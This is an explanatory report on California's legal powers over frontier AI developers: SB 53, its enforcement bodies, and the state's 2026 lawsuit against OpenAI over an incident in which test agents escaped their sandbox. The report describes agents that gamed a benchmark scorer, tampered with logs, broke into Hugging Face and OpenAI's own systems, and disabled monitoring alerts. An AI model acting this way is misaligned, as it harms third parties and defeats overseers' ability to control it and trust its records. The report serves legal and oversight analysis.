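# California's Authority over Frontier AI Developers and AI Security Incidents

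## Which California bodies can act against an AI developer, and what is an AI security incident?

California's authority over artificial intelligence (AI) developers comes from state laws that let its officials and courts investigate, sue or otherwise bind the companies that build AI systems. One statute, in force since January 2026, specifically covers the most capable models. The rest is general law on business practices, public nuisances, personal data, computer crime and charities, most of which predates AI. How far these laws reach became a practical question in November 2026, when the state's attorney general sued OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, over a July attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

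### Models, agents and test environments

An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training by running the program over huge amounts of data. A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and usually called SB 53, defines it as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including later rounds of training. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year are "large" frontier developers and have heavier duties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*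 put the number of companies the law covers at about five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

An AI agent is a model that a developer or user has connected to software tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and given a multi-step task to carry out with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to act on, an agent can send messages, run code or log in to servers itself.

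Developers test what their agents can do, including whether they can break into computers. They normally run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated set of machines with no open route to the internet or to the company's other systems. The isolation is rarely total. Test machines may need to fetch software from outside, for example, and any such channel is a possible way out. The quality of the isolation matters more if the model under test lacks the protections of a finished product. The California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes from its experimental models safeguards that it includes in its public ones. If so, the sandbox and the people watching it were outsiders' main protection.

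### Four kinds of AI security incident

"AI security incident" covers four kinds of event. The law treats them differently, largely because the developer may be the victim, the source of the harm, or the supplier of a tool that someone else used.

**Theft of or tampering with a model.** Suppose a departing engineer copies the weights of an unreleased model to a private drive and sells them. The developer is the victim, and trade-secret and computer-crime law apply to the engineer. Any state complaint against the developer would concern how well it guarded the weights. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to follow those published practices. The theft counts as a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report to the state, only if it results in death or bodily injury. The same condition applies if an intruder alters the weights.

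An AI agent could break into a computer system without anyone at its developer intending it. For example, a developer might leave an agent in a sandbox overnight with a programming problem, and the agent might get out through a flaw in the sandbox, reach the internet and use a leaked password to search a parts supplier's server for the answer. Computer-crime statutes generally require that a person acted knowingly or intentionally, which is hard to show when no person chose the target or knew of the intrusion. The state may then find it easier to bring civil claims about careless testing or misleading promises of safety.

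**A leak of personal data.** A faulty update to a chatbot shows some users the stored conversations of others, including names and medical details. Data-security and privacy laws govern this incident, even if there was no intruder and the model is far below the SB 53 threshold, because they apply based on the kind of information exposed and whether the company protected it.

**Use of a model by attackers.** If an extortion gang subscribes to a coding model and uses it to write ransomware that locks a school district's files, the gang commits the crime. The developer's legal exposure depends on its safeguards and what it had told customers about them. California has acted against companies outside AI whose products were too easy for criminals to exploit. In December 2025, the California Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Hyundai and Kia over easily stolen cars. The carmakers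 agreed to install a free security update and compensate eligible owners. The settlement creates no precedent for AI, but it shows how civil enforcement can change a product.

These categories overlap. The complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company's agents got into foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, which would make a single event both a break-in and a possible leak.

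### Who can act

Several state and local offices have some power over AI developers. Their main roles are as follows.

| Body | Investigate | Sue or penalize | Receive reports | Make rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general and Department of Justice | Yes, including by subpoena | Civil suits and criminal prosecutions | Employee reports under SB 53 | No general power over frontier models |
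| Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Reviews incident reports | No power under SB 53 | Critical safety incidents and risk summaries | Narrow power to recognize equivalent federal reporting rules |
| California Privacy Protection Agency | Yes, on personal data | Fines through administrative proceedings | Privacy complaints | Privacy regulations |
| District attorneys and some city attorneys | Yes | Prosecutions and certain civil suits | No role under SB 53 | No |
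| Governor | Through state agencies | No direct role | Reports from Cal OES and the attorney general | Signs or vetoes bills |
| Legislature | Through hearings | No | Reports from Cal OES and the attorney general | Passes statutes |

The attorney general, currently Rob Bonta, is elected and heads the California Department of Justice. His office can issue investigative subpoenas, which are orders to produce documents or testify, before it decides whether to sue. He enforces general law as well as SB 53. In *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, the California Attorney General's Office cited two legal advisories to businesses that develop, sell or use AI, and said these businesses must comply with existing California law no matter how new the technology is. The advisories give the office's interpretation of the law, which a court can disagree with.

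Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. He must recover them in a civil action, so he has to persuade a court first. Brookings overstates his power when it describes him as able to impose them.

Cal OES normally coordinates the state's response to disasters. Under SB 53, it also receives reports of critical safety incidents, and its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the portal where developers and members of the public can file them confidentially. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. It can share reports with other state agencies, the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but SB 53 gives it no power to fine a developer or halt a test.

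The California Privacy Protection Agency has stronger powers over a narrower subject, consumer privacy. Voters created it in 2020, and it can write privacy regulations, audit businesses and impose administrative fines for violations of the state's consumer privacy law. Its authority could cover a leak of chatbot conversations, but it would not cover the theft of model weights unless personal information was also involved.

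California's elected county district attorneys handle most criminal prosecutions. They can also sue over unfair business practices on the public's behalf, as can the city attorneys of San Francisco and the largest cities, and local government lawyers can bring public nuisance cases. SB 53 overrides any local law adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties or very large property losses. On a plain reading, though, this provision does not stop local prosecutors from suing under statewide statutes, and SB 53 separately preserves remedies under other laws.

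The legislature and the governor act mainly by changing the rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in 2024 and then signed SB 53 (Axios, *Newsom signs major California AI bill*, 2025). The California Governor's Office (2025) said SB 53 builds on an expert report that Newsom had requested. The California Department of Technology now collects public input on who should count as a frontier developer. It must send recommendations to the legislature by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, but it cannot change the definitions itself.

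### No license before release

None of these bodies can license a frontier model, that is, decide before release whether its developer may offer it to the public. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model, but not to obtain anyone's approval. The statute also does not set a level of safety that the model must reach. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained when considering the bill that developers must disclose whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but that the bill sets no particular standard for managing them.

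In 2026 the legislature passed SB 813, which concerns outside experts who assess AI systems. Newsom signed it on September 9. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating expert auditors. It expressly does not require a developer to undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating a model, and Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. If a developer does commission an audit, it is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a later lawsuit over harm. An earlier version of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the attorney general designate private organizations to certify models, and would have given developers of certified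 models a presumption of reasonable care in injury lawsuits. The enacted law contains neither provision. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry for AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

Some in the industry want more regulation. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a draft of the bill, quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to airplanes and argued for mandatory testing, with power to block or reverse a release that fails. Regulating in advance this way can prevent harm if the regulator knows what to test for and can keep up with the developers.

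A lawsuit after an incident can draw on evidence of what actually happened, but it comes late. SB 53 applies earlier by making developers disclose information in advance, though it leaves the decision to release with them. A lawsuit can also affect future conduct. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor whom Myrow interviewed in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, said a judge in the OpenAI case could order better monitoring and other safeguards. He also said discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence between the parties, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow added that a settlement before trial could limit that account. A court order like the one Ho described is the closest California comes to controlling how a developer tests its models, but it would bind only the defendant.

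### Civil and criminal enforcement

In a civil enforcement case, such as the OpenAI suit, the state asks a court for money or for an order governing the defendant's conduct. It usually has to show that its account is more likely true than not. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants injunctions (orders to do or stop doing something), the return of money or property obtained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each proven violation.

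A criminal case can lead to a conviction and, for individuals, prison, so the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. For most serious offenses, it must also prove a guilty state of mind. Companies can be criminal defendants, but their guilt ordinarily depends on the acts and knowledge of the people who work for them. If an AI agent broke into a server without instructions, a prosecutor would have to identify a human decision that meets the elements of the offense.

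### State power, federal law and the home-state advantage

California does not need permission from Congress to pass laws such as SB 53. Every state has the police power, which is the general power to legislate for the health, safety and welfare of its people. The federal government has only the powers that the US Constitution grants it, but valid federal law preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, or by regulating a field so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room. Federal law also preempts a state law when a company cannot obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do.

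SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. In his signing message, which Axios quoted, Newsom accepted that the state would need to align its rules with any federal standards that matched or exceeded SB 53's protections. Bonta has resisted broader proposals for federal preemption. In 2025 he and 35 other attorneys general urged Congress to reject a provision that would have preempted state laws on AI risks, arguing that states must be free to use existing laws and devise new ones.

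*California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025) notes that many of the major AI companies have their headquarters in California. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not require a California address, but these headquarters give the state an enforcement advantage over most others. California courts can generally hear claims against a company based there wherever the harm occurred, and the company's records and engineers are likely to be easier to subpoena. A state where people only use a model may have a claim about the product, while California may also be where the model was trained and tested.

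An order that changed how OpenAI builds its models in San Francisco would affect users everywhere. Brookings expects SB 53 to have a similar effect because companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices for different states, though the statute cannot guarantee this.

California's economy and budget also benefit from investment in these companies. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that put AI-related venture capital in California at $366 billion in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The article says the state receives about 90% of all US venture capital, but also that it receives three times as much as the other states combined, and these figures don't quite agree. By either figure, the companies California may have to sue are among its largest sources of new investment. The article also says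 this funding helped turn a multibillion-dollar state deficit into a surplus.

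## What happened in the Hugging Face attack, and how did California respond?

California began investigating OpenAI because of a cybersecurity test the company ran in July 2026. The AI agents being tested left their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most of what the public knows about the attack comes from OpenAI and from outside researchers it allowed to examine its records, and the state relies on much of the same material. The state and OpenAI disagree about whether the company should have foreseen the attack and how much it has disclosed about dozens of other incidents.

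### The attack and its discovery

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, running with reduced safeguards, could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The benchmark, a standard set of test problems, was ExploitGym, according to Fortune (2026). In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent is a separate running copy of a model with its own task, so a few models can power hundreds of agents. This is why CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* refers to two models while other accounts count hundreds of agents.

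*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that from July 7 to July 13, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, was one of three outside investigators. They found that the agents took less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark. The agents then worked together for days to get the scorer, the software that grades the answers, to accept their cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs.

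The break-in at Hugging Face came at the end of that week, on July 11–13 according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The California Attorney General's Office says it lasted roughly two and a half days. About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), which took the figures from the state's complaint. The article, labeled "AI-assisted", also gives a total of roughly 17,600 attacker actions. OpenAI has said that its AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

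Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed the breach on July 16. By OpenAI's account, OpenAI concluded on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. The California Attorney General's Office says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August. He reports that OpenAI had already investigated internally and asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, then learned that they were no longer valid. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI's investigation had found the credentials but not the attack. In both, OpenAI's monitoring failed to stop the attack while it was in progress.

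OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. In a July 29 update, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done in its own and Hugging Face's networks and how they had affected other third parties.

Accounts also differ on what the break-in was for. Fortune reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The outside investigators thought the main aim was to work out how the scorer functioned, according to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, noze's summary of their report. In both accounts the agents were trying to get a good test result, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. California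 has therefore built its case on what OpenAI's staff decided before the attack.

### Two reports and their limits

OpenAI and the outside investigators each published a technical report on August 26. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives their lengths as 37 and 91 pages, respectively.

Wijk and Cotra, staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote the outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), with Greenblatt, who worked under contract to METR. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They stated that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. According to noze, they took no payment.

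Fortune reported, however, that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7–13, the week of the attack. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it cannot settle what OpenAI knew in May or June, or what happened in other incidents. The records are also in doubt because of the attempts to tamper with logs and because, according to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, or falsified. A court reconstructing the attack would need to check the agents' transcripts against other evidence, such as Hugging Face's server records.

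OpenAI's own report on the earlier period contains much that helps the state. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that the company found the behavior behind the attack had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developer intends) as much as a failure of security. It also said it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

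OpenAI had reduced safeguards for the test. It concluded that the system-level guardrails in its customer products would have detected the incident as unsafe, which suggests that it already had a tool that could have raised an alarm. OpenAI may not have been able to simply switch them on, because a test of whether a model can attack computers may not work if a safeguard interrupts every attempt. However, a developer could let the test continue and send the alerts to a person.

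Hindsight also makes warning signs look clearer than they were. A sign that stands out in August, when investigators know what they are looking for, may have been one odd log entry among thousands in June. To show that the attack was foreseeable, the state will need evidence of who at OpenAI saw these signs at the time and how they interpreted them. The published reports probably don't contain that evidence, but internal messages might.

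### Other incidents in 2026

The state says there were outside targets besides Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, the month before the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's Office also lists attacks on databases of widely used code and on informational websites, as well as the access to foreign health databases mentioned above, though it does not name the countries in that passage. It says that OpenAI and third parties identified these incidents after the Hugging Face attack, but the incidents may have happened earlier.

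The state alleges that in one incident, swarms of experimental agents compromised OpenAI's own internal infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Administrators can typically change settings and permissions that ordinary users cannot, possibly including the controls meant to contain the agents.

While the state was investigating, OpenAI made two further disclosures about monitoring its models. According to the complaint, as reported by the Associated Press, OpenAI said in early October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, the company published research which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The state can use these disclosures as evidence of continuing danger, while OpenAI can cite them as evidence that it looks for and reports such problems.

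Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, have broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic disclosed three such breaches on July 30, which took place during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. In September, Bonta and a bipartisan group of other attorneys general wrote to Congress about what the California Department of Justice called "critical cyber safety incidents at multiple frontier AI labs", and asked for immediate regulation of large AI models and their developers.

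Weak supervision of models being tested also appears to be common. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports METR's testimony to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models, or on written instructions to restrain them.

### From investigation to subpoena

In September, Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. His department said it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law.

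OpenAI announced on September 25 that it was pausing training of its most capable models, and the pause ended on October 1, according to Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint. Bonta served his investigative subpoena on September 30, during the pause. Some press accounts date the subpoena to October, probably because his department announced it the next day in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

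The California Department of Justice described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI and its models. Bonta said developers have a responsibility to ensure that they do not "perpetrate or enable cyberattacks", whether during testing or after release. This was an early sign that he did not consider testing an excuse.

The attorney general's power to demand information before suing comes from section 11180 of the California Government Code and the sections that follow it. These sections allow the head of a state department to investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction and possible violations of law. As head of the Department of Justice, the attorney general can use them to demand written answers, documents and testimony. He can issue the subpoena without a judge's permission or evidence that the company has broken the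 law. Officials generally may not disclose confidential business information they obtain this way, with exceptions that include testimony in court.

If a company refuses to comply, or produces less than the attorney general thinks it owes, he can petition a superior court to enforce the subpoena. The court orders the company to appear and explain itself. If the court finds that the subpoena was properly issued, it orders the company to comply. Disobeying that order can be contempt of court, which carries fines and, for individuals, possible jail time.

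A company can contest the subpoena at that stage, but the test favors the state. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court asked whether the agency had authority to inquire, whether the demand was definite enough, and whether the information was reasonably relevant. Companies can also withhold privileged communications with their lawyers and ask for their trade secrets to be protected.

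Dissatisfied with OpenAI's answers, Bonta filed suit 47 days after serving the subpoena. He could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena and continued investigating, but none of the press accounts of the lawsuit mentions an enforcement petition. Suing allowed the state to seek discovery under a judge's supervision, but it also committed the state to its legal claims before it had the details it says it needs.

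### The complaint

Bonta filed the complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, in the name of the People of the State of California. The named defendants are OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. The complaint also lists 100 unnamed "Does" as defendants, which lets the state add parties later. The state makes the allegations "on information and belief", meaning it believes they are true but does not claim to know them all firsthand.

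One claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, California's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right or interest that a community shares.

Both claims rest on the allegation that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight, while telling the public that it had strict controls. The California Attorney General's Office argues that OpenAI understood the risk, noting that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The office also says that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. For example, according to Headwaters Wire, the complaint alleges that OpenAI did not put in place the continuous monitoring required by its Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on severe risks.

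Bonta calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and he rejects the description of it as a case of "rogue" AI. In a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI has described agents taking dangerous actions "that no human directed". Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company can create the conditions for an attack without directing it. The state's case depends on what OpenAI knew about those conditions.

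The state also accuses OpenAI of thwarting its investigation. It says the company responded with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint says OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with the September subpoena. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons for some of the redactions, such as privilege or the security of the affected organizations, but no court has examined them.

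The state asks for the following remedies, as IBTimes UK and Headwaters Wire report.

| Remedy | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Injunction | Order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models, or what it tells the public about this |
| Abatement | Require OpenAI to end the alleged public nuisance |
| Restoration of money or property | Return what OpenAI acquired through unfair competition |
| Disgorgement | Take away profits from the alleged misconduct |
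| Civil penalties | $2,500 against each defendant for each violation proven at trial |

The penalties could be small. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The state could seek far more by counting violations differently, such as by the number of customers who saw a misleading statement. Disgorgement may be difficult because the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal one that OpenAI had not sold access to. The state would need another way to connect the company's profits to the alleged conduct. The orders to change OpenAI's practices are probably the most important part of the request.

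Part of the state's concern is about future models. The California Attorney General's Office says that OpenAI's models in development are far more advanced than those on the market. It also cites the industry's attempts to have AI models build the next generation of models, and quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about an irreversible loss of control in the near future. The state does not need to prove these predictions to show that OpenAI mishandled its tests in July, but they support its argument that a penalty for past conduct would not be enough.

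### The figure of 80 losses of control

The most widely repeated number in the case is 80, but accounts differ on what it refers to. In the complaint, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". The office put the figure at "at least 80" in its announcement of the suit, according to Headwaters Wire. Bonta told reporters that OpenAI knew of 80 incidents "involving loss of control and access to third-party networks and websites", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026). According to the summary of Katz's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (2026), the agents escaped containment more than 80 times.

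IBTimes UK points out that the company itself reported these 80 cases; they are not confirmed cyberattacks. "Loss of control" can cover anything from an agent opening a public web page that it was supposed to have no way of reaching to an agent breaking into a hospital's database. Bonta's wording suggests that the incidents involved outside systems, but access to a website need not be an attack or cause harm.

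The figure could still help the state in court, because a company's own statement is generally admissible against it. The state would not have to prove from scratch that the incidents occurred, and even if most were minor, 80 of them would make it hard for OpenAI to present the Hugging Face attack as an isolated event. But a developer that looks carefully for such incidents will find more of them than one that doesn't, so the number is a poor basis for comparing OpenAI with its competitors. Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding the descriptions that would show how serious the incidents were.

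### OpenAI's response

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. There is some support for this, since Anthropic's models also broke into other organizations' systems and Bonta himself has referred to incidents at several companies. But a company normally can't defend itself by showing that others in its industry have the same problem. Prosecutors and regulators can rarely sue everyone at once, and the state's claims depend on OpenAI's particular statements and its handling of particular warnings. The argument may have more force when a court decides on a remedy, because OpenAI could say that an order binding it alone would put it at a disadvantage while its competitors continue testing as before.

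Pusateri also told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published its findings, and he pointed to detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. He said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. Earlier, after the September subpoena, he said that the company would provide information about the incident and had notified affected organizations, according to IBTimes UK.

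OpenAI has published a good deal about the Hugging Face attack, including facts that embarrass the company. The state mostly complains about the lack of detail on the other incidents. The correspondence between OpenAI and the attorney general's office would show how much information the company offered and what it refused to provide.

OpenAI also promised changes to its testing, including more isolated sandboxes, restrictions on internet access and tighter control of model weights, in an August statement quoted by Lecher (2026) in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*. It said it would put more computing power into chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Its technical report added regular automated security testing and a centralized process for responding to incidents. If these measures work, they could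 weaken the case for a court order, though the state will probably ask for a binding commitment. The state can also point to the October disclosure, made after OpenAI had promised more monitoring, that agents could disable monitoring.

OpenAI's leaders and Bonta also differ more broadly over who should bear the cost of making AI safe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that society needs a "resilience ecosystem" of organizations and people that can withstand and adapt to disruption from AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, they compared this to the roads, seat belts and traffic laws that made cars safer. Bonta argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's unsafe experiments. Altman and Pachocki were discussing the broad release of AI, so their argument is harder to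 apply to a test that outsiders did not know about and gained nothing from.

### Status of the case

The case is at its first stage. As of November 22, there were no reports of a formal answer from OpenAI, a ruling or a transfer to another court. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* covered Bonta's weekly newsletter of that date, in which he repeated his accusation that OpenAI "disregarded red flags".

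A defendant in a California civil case normally has 30 days after receiving the complaint to respond. OpenAI could deny the allegations in an answer, or it could file a demurrer, the state-court counterpart of a motion to dismiss. On a demurrer, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they amount to a valid claim. A ruling for the state would let its claims proceed without deciding whether OpenAI did what the state alleges.

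OpenAI could also try to move ("remove") the case to federal court, generally within 30 days as well. Companies often remove lawsuits on the ground that the parties are citizens of different states, but OpenAI cannot do that here because a state is not a citizen of any state. It would need to show that the claims raise a federal question or find another specific basis in federal law. A defense that federal law preempts the state's claims is ordinarily not enough, so OpenAI may have to make that argument in state court.

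## What does California's frontier AI law require?

SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk and to report certain serious incidents to the state. The largest developers must also follow the safety plans they publish. Most of the law is in the California Business and Professions Code, starting at section 22757.10, and its whistleblower rules are in the Labor Code.

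### Who must comply

The law applies to a developer based on the computing power used or intended for training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. It covers the developer from the start of training, so some duties can begin before the model is finished. A company that lightly adapts someone else's frontier model is probably not covered, because the definition refers to the computing power that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use".

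The number of duties a developer has depends on its revenue. Its affiliates' revenue also counts toward the $500 million threshold. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it.

Suppose two independent companies each train the same model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and one had $50 million in revenue last year while the other had $600 million. Both are frontier developers, but only the second is a large frontier developer. The enacted text would bind them as follows.

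| Duty or consequence | $50 million developer | $600 million developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report at release | Basic facts only | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Send Cal OES summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
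| Make no materially false statement about following its framework | No | Yes |
| Refrain from retaliating against covered employees, and tell them their rights | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | No | Yes |
| Face civil penalties under SB 53 | No | Up to $1 million per violation |

If the smaller company belonged to a group with more than $500 million in revenue, it would have every duty in the table. As an independent company, it must still report a critical safety incident, but SB 53 sets no penalty for failing to do so. The attorney general would have to use another law, such as the Unfair Competition Law, to act against the company.

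Computing power is a rough measure of danger, because better training methods could produce a dangerous model below the threshold. The legislature acknowledged in the statute that smaller developers' models might need further legislation. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general rewrite the definitions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but the final law leaves changes to the legislature. The California Department of Technology set a deadline of June 1, 2026, for public input on its first recommendations.

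### The frontier AI framework

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework describes the developer's methods for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It must cover ten subjects, including:

- the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards it applies as a result, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
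- its use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased model weights
- its response to critical safety incidents
- risks from internal use, including a model getting around the company's oversight.

The law leaves the content of these policies largely to the developer. For example, a company might promise not to release any model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent until an outside laboratory has tested the model's safeguards. SB 53 does not require that promise, but a large developer that made it and skipped the test would break the law. This gives companies a reason to make vague promises, which are harder to break. Developers must explain their approach to outside assessment, but Mission Local points out that SB 53, unlike the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, does not require them to hire third-party auditors.

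The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not define "material change." The statute also appears to let a developer work under a weaker framework for up to 30 days before telling the public.

A justification explains why the framework changed, but it need not list every change. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks with the companies' own accounts of what they had revised. The accounts failed to identify 64% of material changes. They still missed 30% under a more lenient test, which required them only to mention the relevant commitment or type of commitment, not to say how it had changed. Developers were also less likely to identify changes that weakened a commitment than changes that strengthened one.

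These figures depend on many judgments about what counts as a material change. An AI model did the first round of coding, and no person other than Zhu independently coded the changes. The study also includes revisions made before SB 53 took effect, so it is not evidence that companies have broken the law. It does show that a developer could provide the required justification and still leave readers unaware of much of what it changed.

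Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) announced the company's SB 53 framework in December 2025. By July 2026 the framework had gone through four versions, according to Zhu. Anthropic published an itemized list of changes but removed the three earlier versions from its portal, so readers could not check the list against them there.

### Transparency reports and internal use

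A developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model it deploys and for each substantially modified version. The smaller company in the example need only include its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The larger company must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. Either company can include this information in a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model.

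Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

Under SB 53, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company can therefore use a model internally for months without publishing a transparency report on it. OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face attack mainly on an unreleased research model of this kind.

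A large developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must do this every three months unless it informs Cal OES in writing of another reasonable schedule.

The statute does not specify what a summary must contain. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found little guidance and proposed that developers disclose information about a model's capabilities, how they use it, its safeguards and who oversees it. Without a common standard, one company could send a detailed account and another a short assurance that the risk was low, and Cal OES would struggle to compare them.

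### Critical safety incidents

Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents, which SB 53 limits to the following:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
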